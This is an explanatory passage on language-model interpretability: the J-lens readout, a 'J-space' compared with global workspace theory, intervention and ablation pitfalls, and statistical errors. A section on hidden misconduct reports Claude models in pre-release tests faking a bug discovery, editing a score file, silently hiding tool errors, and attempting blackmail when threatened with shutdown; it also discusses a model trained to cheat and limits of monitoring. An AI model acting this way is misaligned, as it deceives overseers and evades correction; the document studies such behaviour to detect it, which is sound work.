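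At any one position, the readout changes with depth. In roughly the first third of the layers, it is mostly noise. In the middle layers, "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" rank near the top. In the last few layers, these words give way to the token the model is about to write. The readout also follows the progress of the count across positions, showing words for counting and then "halfway" and "done", neither of which appears in the prompt or the answer.

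The progress words are more informative than the words about thought, which are weak evidence that the model was introspecting because the prompt had mentioned introspection. In a related experiment, a concept appeared in the readout almost as often when the prompt only mentioned it, without any instruction, as when the prompt told the model to concentrate on it.

### The J-space

At each layer, every token has a J-lens vector, the direction that most directly raises that token's score in the readout. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors can usually produce any activation vector. The researchers therefore define the **J-space** as the set of vectors that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. To find the J-space part of an activation, software looks for the closest such sum and treats the remainder as outside the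 J-space.

In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found meaningful content in the J-space from about layer 38 to layer 92. Within that range, the J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations, after they subtracted what random directions would explain. About 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once, a figure they got by adding vectors to the sum until the next one helped no more than a random direction would.

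Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words tend to appear together. When the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the readout already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of 80 unrelated words, the readout at any point included only about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers, and one or two in a single layer. When all 80 words came from one category, the readout included nearly all of them after the model had read only the first few. When the category changed, words from the old category disappeared within a few tokens.

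This small part of the activations has a large effect. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In another, it had to answer questions such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The researchers replaced the model's representation of the item, or of the unstated intermediate step, with that of an alternative. They did this with the J-lens vectors, and also with representations they had built without the J-lens and split into two parts:

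| What they replaced | New item among the model's five likeliest words | Answer changed to fit the new intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the other representation | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the first experiment and 10 to 15 per cent in the second. The first result follows partly from the method, because the researchers chose J-lens vectors for their effect on the model's output. The second is more surprising, because the model never writes "spider" when it answers "8", yet swapping the "spider" vector for "ant" changed the answer to "6".

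### What survives without it

To suppress the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They spared words that the intact model was about to write, so that the test would affect its intermediate steps rather than its ability to name the answer. Over the widest range of layers, suppression had these effects on Sonnet 4.5:

| Little or no loss | Below the level of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller intact model |
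|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step questions (close to zero) |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Answering trivia questions |
| Judging sentiment | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps take over work that the J-space would otherwise do. They describe the tasks the model can still do as "automatic" and say that the J-space supports flexible reasoning.

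The table also fits a simpler explanation. The tasks on the left all have the model choose from options or copy from a passage, while those on the right all require it to produce something new. Trivia questions, for instance, ask for a remembered fact, just as many multiple-choice questions do. The mathematics result counts against this explanation, because writing out the steps also means producing new text. The model's continued fluency on ordinary text counts against it too. But the researchers admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

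### Swapping Spanish for French

A more precise experiment used the same information in different tasks. The model read a passage in Spanish that never named the language, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. If the activation contains an amount s of the "Spanish" vector and an amount f of the "French" vector, the swap is

new h = h + (f − s) · v(Spanish) + (s − f) · v(French)

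With s = 5 and f = 1, for example, it subtracts four units of "Spanish" and adds four of "French". The rest of the activation stays the same.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
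| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The researchers found the same pattern with eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in every kind of task, including tasks where the swap had no effect. A word may therefore appear in the readout even when the model is not using it for the task.

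The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still use unaltered activations at the Spanish words when it continued the passage. The result shows that the model can continue in Spanish without the "Spanish" vector at the question, but it does not rule out that the J-space contributes to writing Spanish.

Information can also guide the output without appearing in the readout. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". Swapping the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to "65".

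### Whether content enters all at once

The J-space resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. On this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work separately, and a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, commented on drafts of the J-lens paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they found many similarities but said that one important property was missing.

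Dehaene and Naccache argue that in people, information enters the workspace all at once. About 250 milliseconds after a strong enough stimulus, activity in the prefrontal cortex and other regions rises suddenly and sustains itself, an event called ignition. A weaker stimulus causes only local activity that soon fades. A stimulus at the threshold can cause ignition on some trials and only local activity on others. The first draft of the paper included no test of whether the J-space works like this. Dehaene and Naccache proposed showing a model a picture at different levels of contrast, to see whether J-space content switches on suddenly while activity in earlier layers rises gradually.

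Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment with ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, A and B:

input = (1 − α) · B + α · A

They raised α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation h had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

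share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers it rose smoothly with α, but from about layer 38 it stayed near 0 until α reached a threshold, then jumped to near 1. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the depth where the readouts become meaningful.

An average share of 0.5 could mean that every run was near 0.5 or that half the runs favored each country. To distinguish these, the researchers looked at individual runs with the most ambiguous mixture for each pair of countries. In early layers, most runs had a share near 0.5. By about halfway through the model, the J-space part had settled near one of the two countries on most runs, while the part outside the J-space was still between the two on many. A little later, both parts had mostly settled.

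The experiment is good evidence that the model chooses sharply between two interpretations. It is weaker evidence of ignition, because the researchers varied which country the input represented, not how strong the input was. A weak input might still enter the J-space gradually. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge the new result but maintain that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

They also tested whether one item in the J-space prevents others from appearing there. When the model had to think about two concepts while copying a sentence, the two appeared together at the same tokens about as often as chance would predict, but a concept and the answer to 3² − 2 rarely appeared together. The answer reached the top five words somewhere in the sentence on 95 per cent of trials when the calculation was the only extra task, and on 72 per cent when the model also had to think about a concept.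 Dehaene and Naccache take this as a sign of limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those in people.

In their theory, being conscious of information means that it has entered the workspace, but they urge caution in comparing Claude with a human mind, since Claude has no body or lasting memory of events. Other theories tie consciousness to biology or to the physical structure of the brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the findings don't show whether Claude feels anything.

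### Words the output did not show

The researchers also used the J-lens to look for signs of misconduct that a model's output did not reveal. Most of these cases come from tests of Claude models before release:

| Situation | What the model did | Words in the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in an operating system's kernel | Found none, and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery | "panic" as it changed course, then "fake" |
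| Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score | Edited the file containing the score | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| A tool gave Opus 4.6 a wrong result | Substituted the right one without saying so | "hiding", "secret" |
| Opus 4.5 received invented search results | Left them out of its answer | "fake", "injection", "fraud" |

In the first case, "fake" appeared before the model had written anything that suggested deception. "Panic" is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues count it as an emotional reaction, but "kernel panic" is the ordinary term for a fatal kernel error, and the model was searching kernel code. "Hiding" also has an innocent explanation, since it appeared before the tool had returned the wrong result, and the researchers trace it to instructions that described the model's use of tools as private.

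In another test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The readout included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the J-lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments like the last two, such as "scenario" and "simulation". The model then called the situation a test in its written reasoning in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, although it still refused in most runs. However, the researchers compared these runs only with runs of the unaltered model, so they can't tell how much of the change would have occurred if they had removed 28 unrelated words.

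They also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, they made the response begin with "I" and read the J-lens at that word. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were common in this model and almost absent from a normal one. But many of these words had already appeared after the first stage of training, in which the model only learned from documents about cheating, so they may partly reflect the subject of those documents rather than an intention to deceive.

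These examples show what a person can find when they already know where to look. For a more systematic test, the researchers gave an AI agent the J-lens and 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented internally in six transcripts. In four of the transcripts, the agent did about as well as one using a natural-language autoencoder, a method that takes more compute and trains a network to describe activations in sentences. In another, the model had answered an English message in Russian. According to the autoencoder, the model had identified the writer as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, but the J-lens showed nothing Russian that early. The correct answers came from earlier work with the autoencoder, so the test favours that method and measures agreement between the two tools rather than accuracy.

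### When a word is missing

The J-lens can show only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a **template lens**. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that ended just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the activations at those points and adjusted for what the passages for other words had in common. This lens could show "blackmail" as a whole word, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer.

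Even a list of the right words doesn't show how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model working out how many legs a spider has or from one reading a story about eight spiders. A word may also reflect an instruction rather than how the model represents the input. When the model was instructed to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the readout, but the activations outside the J-space still represented the code as JavaScript.

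Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether the cause is noise or content they have failed to recognise. They also don't know why readouts from the early layers are noisy. Those layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian may be too crude to read layers so far from the output.

An absent word is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using the concept, as the line-length experiment showed. In another example, the J-lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in that order as the model calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. But replacing the 4 or the 17 in the J-space with another number has almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. When the researchers used J-lens vectors as the nodes of an attribution graph, they didn't have to train a second network or label anything, but most of the influence on the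 output came from what the vectors left out.

A word such as "fake" in the middle layers can be a reason to read a transcript closely, but its absence doesn't show that nothing is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour the model has practised enough might bypass the J-space, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient.

### Tests outside Anthropic

Outsiders can't apply the J-lens to Claude, but Anthropic has released the code and Neuronpedia hosts a version for open models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His account appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited.

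A replication of this kind can show that the J-lens works on a model Anthropic did not build, but it can't check the auditing cases, which involve Claude's own activations. Results may also differ between models. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the unstated step in 50 two-step questions, the answer changed as predicted 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. They don't know whether much smaller models have a comparable J-space.

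## Testing whether an active component affects the output

A component can be active without affecting the output. Later layers may not use the direction it writes in, or another component may cancel its contribution. In the J-lens experiments, for example, "Spanish" appeared even in tasks where swapping it didn't change the output. Researchers have to change a component's activation to find out whether it affects the output.

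The effect of ablating a component depends on the rest of the model. Suppose an answer depends on whether a later feature is on, and components A and B each add 3 to that feature's input. If the feature's threshold is 2, ablating either component leaves an input of 3, so the feature stays on and neither component seems to matter, even though ablating both would turn the feature off. If the threshold is 5, ablating either one turns the feature off, so each seems to be responsible for the whole answer.

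### Choosing the intervention

Researchers first have to decide what value to give the component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the usual options on a single scale. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a component's activation is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, and the researcher sets it to v while the model runs on the first, then

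dose = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged. A dose of −1 gives it the activation from the other prompt. A dose of 0 puts it halfway between, so it no longer carries any information about which of the two prompts the model is reading. Here are the doses for two components with invented activations, both of which average 3 over a large set of texts:

| New activation | Component with activations of 6 and 2 | Component with activations of 6 and 5 |
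|---|---|---|
| The value from the other prompt | −1 | −1 |
| The average, 3 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Zero | −2 | −11 |
| Reversed, −6 | −5 | −23 |

Setting the second component's activation to zero changes it by six times the difference between its activations on the two prompts. Relative to that difference, the change made by using zero or the average varies from one pair of prompts to the next. Swapping in the activation from a matched prompt always changes the activation by exactly that difference, and it uses a value that the model produces on its own.

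Zero is a more natural value for a learned feature, which is off at most tokens. But Ameisen and colleagues often found that setting features to zero was too weak to change the output, so they reversed them or held them at larger negative multiples. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. In the acronym example, the group for saying A in the middle contained a single feature, while the group for saying D at the start had six. Reversing the single feature barely changed the output, but holding it at −5 times its original value had an effect. The strength needed therefore depends partly on how the second network happened to divide up a concept, so it is a poor measure of how much the model relies on that concept.

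Changing several components at once can reveal the influence of components that compensate for each other, like A and B above, but it doesn't show which of them mattered. The control intervention should disturb the model about as much as the real one. Comparison with random components was enough to show the weakness of the mathematical and social localizers that Jamaa and colleagues tested, but if the random components are much less active than the chosen ones, ablating them disturbs the model too little for a fair comparison.

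Researchers can also let the attention weights respond to the change or hold them at their original values. Ameisen and colleagues held them fixed, as they did when building the graphs, so that each experiment tested only the kinds of path a graph contains. With the weights fixed, a component that works by directing attention will seem to have no effect.

### Features that write to several layers

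Cross-layer features are harder to change than neurons because each one writes to the MLP outputs of many layers. Strengthening such a feature by adding its output direction at every layer during the run can count its effect more than once.

Suppose strengthening a feature in layer 1 should add 1 to some quantity in the output of layer 2's MLP and 1 to the same quantity in the output of layer 3's MLP. In the original model, layer 2's increase may cause layer 3's, but the transcoder has learned both as direct outputs of the feature. If a researcher adds 1 to layer 2's output, layer 3's MLP adds 1 in response. The researcher then adds another 1 to layer 3's output, so it rises by 2 instead of 1. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

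Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with **constrained patching**:

1. Run the model normally and save the output of each MLP.
2. Choose a range of layers, and adjust the saved outputs in that range by the change in the feature's contribution.
3. Run the model again with those MLPs held at the adjusted outputs, and let the later layers respond.

In the example, layer 3's output now rises by exactly 1, because its MLP can't respond to the change in layer 2. But this also blocks real knock-on effects inside the range. The "Analytics" features in the acronym example act mainly through features in layer 13 and above, so a range that includes those layers prevents most of their effect. A range that stops too early leaves out some of what a feature writes. No single range captures the whole effect. For each group, the researchers chose the range that reduced the answer's score the most, which makes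 a positive result more likely.

Another method, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range after each change. It includes the knock-on effects, but errors build up because the software repeatedly converts activations into features and back.

Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. With attention held fixed, suppressing A is almost certain to lower B, because A's direct effect on B depends on the same weights that produced the edge in the graph. A drop in B is therefore weak evidence that the graph is right. A better test is whether C and the word also respond as predicted, because those responses depend on the original model's MLPs.

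### The sport Michael Jordan plays

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it answered "basketball" with 65 per cent confidence. The graph has two main paths. One runs from features for "plays" and "sport" to features for naming a sport, which promote "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan to features for discussions of basketball, which promote "basketball" and make "football" less likely.

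In the graph, the two paths run in parallel. If the name features worked by activating the sport features, suppressing the name features would also suppress the sport features. When the researchers suppressed either group, the score for "basketball" fell substantially, while the other group changed much less. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the name path also had a large effect on the answer.

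Only half of this result is strong evidence for parallel paths. "Jordan" comes before "sport" in the prompt, and no token can receive information from a later one, so suppressing features at "sport" couldn't have affected features at "Jordan", whatever mechanism the model used. The useful evidence comes from suppressing the name features, which could have lowered the sport features but had comparatively little effect on them. Even this test would miss any influence the name has on where the model attends, because the attention weights were held fixed.

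Neurologists use a similar argument, called **double dissociation**. Some people with damage to the hippocampus can repeat a short list of digits but can't remember new events. This could mean that short-term and long-term memory are separate, or only that remembering events is harder and brain damage affects harder tasks first. Other patients, with damage elsewhere, can repeat only a few digits but form lasting memories fairly normally, which makes the case for separate kinds of memory much stronger.

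In the Jordan experiment, both interventions damaged the same ability, and each spared the other group's activity rather than a second ability. Han and colleagues' study of 46 tasks is closer to the clinical method, because ablating the neurons for any of its four domains hurt performance in that domain more than in the others. Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku falls between these two cases. Suppressing either the path for the last digit or the path for the sum's rough size leaves the other path mostly intact, and each path supplies a different part of the answer.

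### How well graphs predict interventions

Case studies test only the paths that researchers found interesting. For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, ablated every feature one at a time, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A feature's influence, which adds up all its paths to the output, predicted this change best, followed by the strength of its direct edge to the output and then its activation. A graph of these paths is therefore a better guide to which features affect the output than a list of the most active features.

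They also tested predictions about pairs of features. Across 20 prompts, the influence of a source feature on a target in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the target's activation changed when they ablated the source. The comparison ignored signs, so it did not test whether the graph correctly predicted the direction of each change. It also used constrained patching, which nearly guarantees agreement on direct effects, so the correlation for longer paths alone may be lower.

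A stricter test made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the results at each later layer. If u is the resulting change in the original's activations and v is the change in the replacement's, then

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It was about 0.8 one layer after the intervention, although a more detailed breakdown by layer gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8. The normalised squared error, ‖u − v‖²/‖u‖², was about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would give the same error, since 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The replacement model therefore seems to get the size of the change about right at this layer, and most of the error is in the direction.

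Agreement worsened over later layers. The direction gradually became less accurate, but the size could become extremely inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation is the cause, since the divisor no longer grows with the vector.

The case studies, where most interventions worked as predicted, were an easier test. The researchers changed whole groups of features, picked the most effective range of layers, and mainly checked whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. A graph is better at showing which features matter, and what happens a few layers later, than at predicting the size of an effect at the end of a long path.

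### Components that compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if other components make up for its loss. The best-known example is in GPT-2 Small, on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads, known from earlier work, roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

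Someone who ablated only the three heads would conclude that they supply about a tenth of the model's preference for "Mary". Ablating them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head twice:

score = (size of the effect with the three heads removed) − (size of the effect in the intact model)

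A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, and a backup head scores highly. The researchers checked how often this score ranked a known backup above another head. It did so about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model and 50 per cent for guessing.

To test whether the backups respond to any damage of this size, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original set in depth, harm to the task and overall shift in the output. With these sets removed, the figure was only 40 per cent, so the backups respond to the loss of the original three heads in particular. The backups also affect the answer. When the researchers removed those three heads and held the backups at their normal outputs, the gap shrank by a further 0.57.

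Nobody has measured how common such compensation is across tasks. Gong and colleagues tried their score in 12 further tests covering four kinds of mechanism. The score correlated positively with the amount of compensation in 11 of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, they added the heads the score selected to incomplete circuits for continuing repeated text. These heads always worked better than random ones, but they beat the next strongest heads of the same type in only five models.

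Ahmad and colleagues doubt that compensating components are really backups that switch on after damage. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. Many later components opposed these neurons even in the unaltered model, and opposed them less as the researchers lowered the dose. Between doses of 1 and −1, most followed a straight line:

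contribution to the right answer = c + γ × dose

Here c is a constant and γ is the slope. A negative γ means that the component counteracts the main neurons. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat at first and then rise. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of about 9 per cent of each component's range.

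A counterweight changes what an ablation result means. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by 3. That drop correctly measures what the model loses without the neuron, but it understates the neuron's direct contribution of 5.

Of the 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. These proportions don't apply to models in general, because the researchers chose components whose output words were about truth or falsity. But they also tested GPT-2 Small on the "Mary" task, the best-known case of backup. Seven of the ten heads their method could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. At least part of the backup in this task may therefore be opposition that already existed before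 the ablation.

### Activations outside the usual range

An intervention can also produce the predicted answer through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions easily create unnatural activations. Suppose a model's normal activations for some concept fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. An intervention that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle.

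Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, shift activations away from those the model normally produces. These shifts don't undermine many claims if later layers ignore the unusual part. But they can activate a pathway that is inactive on normal text, and if that pathway happens to promote the expected answer, the experiment seems to confirm a false hypothesis. Grant and colleagues say that Lindsey and colleagues' experiments may run this risk, because some multiplied feature activations by up to 15.

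In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway's activation threshold was higher than any input it received from the test prompts, so only an intervention could activate it. The researchers could then identify the interventions that had depended on these pathways by switching the pathways off.

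Measuring how far an intervention moved an activation from its normal neighbours did not identify these cases. In a test on choosing "he" or "she", the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were typically closer to normal activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen got better results by looking at later layers. They repeated each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range in normal runs that gave the same answer, and calculated

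reliance = (preference for the answer − preference with neurons kept in range) / (typical preference in normal runs)

A value above 1 means that out-of-range activity contributes more than the total preference in a typical normal run. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions exceeded 1 on any task.

The rate was much higher for distributed alignment search, an automated method that looks for a direction along which swapping activations between two prompts changes the answer. Liu and Chen prevented it from using the direction it had originally found or the one in which activations varied most. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the 154 successes on subject-verb agreement (32 per cent) then relied on out-of-range neurons, while none of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B did. The Qwen cases are only suspected errors, because later layers may also have reacted to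 the limits on the neurons.

Subtler errors are still possible despite the low overall rate. In the models with planted pathways, the test caught 80 to 94 per cent of successes that came from the wrong mechanism when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. It caught at most 2.6 per cent when every neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual. The experiments covered only three simple language tasks and did not include transcoder features held at large negative multiples. For those features, researchers can at least repeat an intervention at several strengths. If the effect appears only far outside a feature's usual range, it is weak evidence of what the feature does in a normal run.

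## Ruling out false findings

An ablation tests components that a researcher has already selected, but many published scans select components without going on to ablate them. Brain researchers have studied errors in this selection step since the 2000s. The same errors occur in work on language models, where some are easier to catch.

### Many comparisons

For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. They then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, and kept every voxel with a p-value below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the photographs had no effect. Several voxels in the brain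 cavity passed, forming a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres, and so did some in the spinal column.

A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass a threshold of 0.001 even if the scan contained only noise. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at much looser thresholds. All the main software packages already included such corrections, but about a quarter of the relevant studies in the journal NeuroImage in 2008 had not used them. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about correction.

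Testing each unit in a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer requires 131,072 tests. If no unit distinguishes the targets from the controls, about 6,550 will still have a p-value below 0.05. These false positives come from the choice of inputs rather than measurement noise, so a different set of sentences would produce different ones.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

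0.05 / 131,072 = 0.00000038

A unit now has to reach a p-value of about 4 in 10 million, and the chance of even one false positive among all the units is at most 5 per cent. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank k at which

p-value at rank k ≤ 0.05 × k / 131,072

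All units up to that rank pass. If 1,000 units pass, the weakest has a p-value of at most 0.0004, and about 50 of them may be false findings.

Correction doesn't help with a rule that keeps the top 1 per cent of units, because that rule has no significance threshold. It returns 1,310 units even if none is selective. Those units would all have t-values above about 2.3 by chance, and each would look significant on its own. One check is to shuffle the labels, so that random inputs count as targets, and see whether the real list has much higher t-values than the shuffled ones. Another is to make a separate list from each half of the inputs, as in the study of 67 grammatical phenomena, and see how much the two lists overlap.

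Passing a corrected threshold shows only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 240 inputs of each kind, a unit needs a t-value of just over 5 to pass the Bonferroni correction, or a difference of about half a standard deviation. With 24,000 of each, a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation would be enough. Researchers can give a model as many inputs as they like, so they should report the size of a difference as well as its p-value.

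### Selecting and measuring on the same inputs

A corrected list can still make its units look more selective than they are. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", or using the same data both to select part of a dataset and to measure the effect in that part. Some voxels or units are selected because they happened to score well on those data, so the measurement comes out too high. When the researchers applied widely used analyses to pure noise, they found spurious effects.

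A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit at Cambridge, shows that the error can also affect comparisons other than the one used to select voxels. The simulated region responds equally to conditions A and B, and doesn't respond to C or D. Selecting voxels by the difference between A and D favours those in which noise raised the response to A. In the same data, the response to A then appears to exceed the response to B, with a p-value below 0.01. The false difference disappears when the voxels are selected using independent data.

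The distortion is larger when there are fewer inputs. Suppose no unit in a model is selective and activations follow a bell curve. With 240 targets and 240 controls, the top 1 per cent of units would show an average difference of about 0.24 standard deviations on those inputs. With ten of each, as in the standard theory-of-mind localizer, the average would be about 1.35 standard deviations, which would look like a very strong preference. On new inputs, both averages would be close to zero.

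This can be checked by selecting units on one set of inputs and measuring them on another. Most localizer studies do this in their ablations, because they test the ablated model on other material. But the new inputs have to differ in more than their exact wording. If the target sentences and the test sentences all use the same 20 verbs, a unit that responds to those verbs will pass the check.

Circularity is harder to notice when researchers select something other than units. If they try steering at every layer and report only the layer with the largest effect, they have selected and measured on the same prompts. Ameisen and colleagues did something similar when they chose, for each group of features, the range of layers that lowered the answer's score most. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer and steering strength on some prompts and reporting the effect on others.

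Sorting units into groups can have the same result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a treatment that has no overall effect on a population of neurons. If researchers divide the neurons by their activity beforehand, the quiet ones seem to become more active, because some of them were unusually quiet at the first measurement. The same could happen when a researcher compares a model's units before and after further training but uses different texts each time. The researcher can easily avoid this by running both versions on the same texts, because any unit that training left unaffected will then show no change.

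### Inferring deception from an active feature

Even a real, accurately measured response can lead to a false conclusion about what the model is doing. Researchers scanned rats and found that mothers had more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) uses this as an example of **reverse inference**, inferring a mental process from the activity of a region. The inference is weak if many other processes also activate the region.

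To measure how weak, Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. It was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19 per cent) and 199 of 2,353 others (8.5 per cent). The ratio of these two rates, about 2.3, is called the Bayes factor, and it shows how much the activity should change one's mind:

odds after seeing the activity = odds before × Bayes factor

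Someone who thought a task was equally likely to involve language or not would move to odds of 2.3 to 1 that it did, or a probability of 69 per cent. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

A learned feature can have a far higher Bayes factor than Broca's area and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a "deception" feature is on in 90 per cent of a model's deceptive answers and only 2 per cent of its honest ones, and that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 answers, the counts would be:

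| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Feature off | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The Bayes factor is 90/2, or 45, which counts as strong evidence. But of the 2,088 answers with the feature on, only 90 (4.3 per cent) are deceptive. The others might be honest answers about fraud, or stories in which a character lies. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers, 98 per cent of the answers with the feature on would be deceptive. Reporting only that figure would be very misleading about how the feature would perform in ordinary use.

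A researcher can detect this error by reading a random sample of ordinary text in which the feature is on. Brain researchers could rarely do the equivalent. Poldrack had to rely on published experiments, which the database sorted into categories as broad as "language" and "memory". A researcher with a model can count how often a feature is on in millions of texts. The base rate of deception is harder to find. The figure of 4.3 per cent would rise to 31 per cent if one answer in 100 were deceptive, and fall below 0.5 per cent if one in 10,000 were.

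Poldrack suggests looking for further evidence, such as behaviour that supports the same conclusion, or activity in a whole set of regions. A second sign of deception with the same Bayes factor would raise the probability from 4.3 to 67 per cent, but only if the two signs were independent, which would not be true of two features that both respond to the word "fraud".

### Networks that have learned nothing

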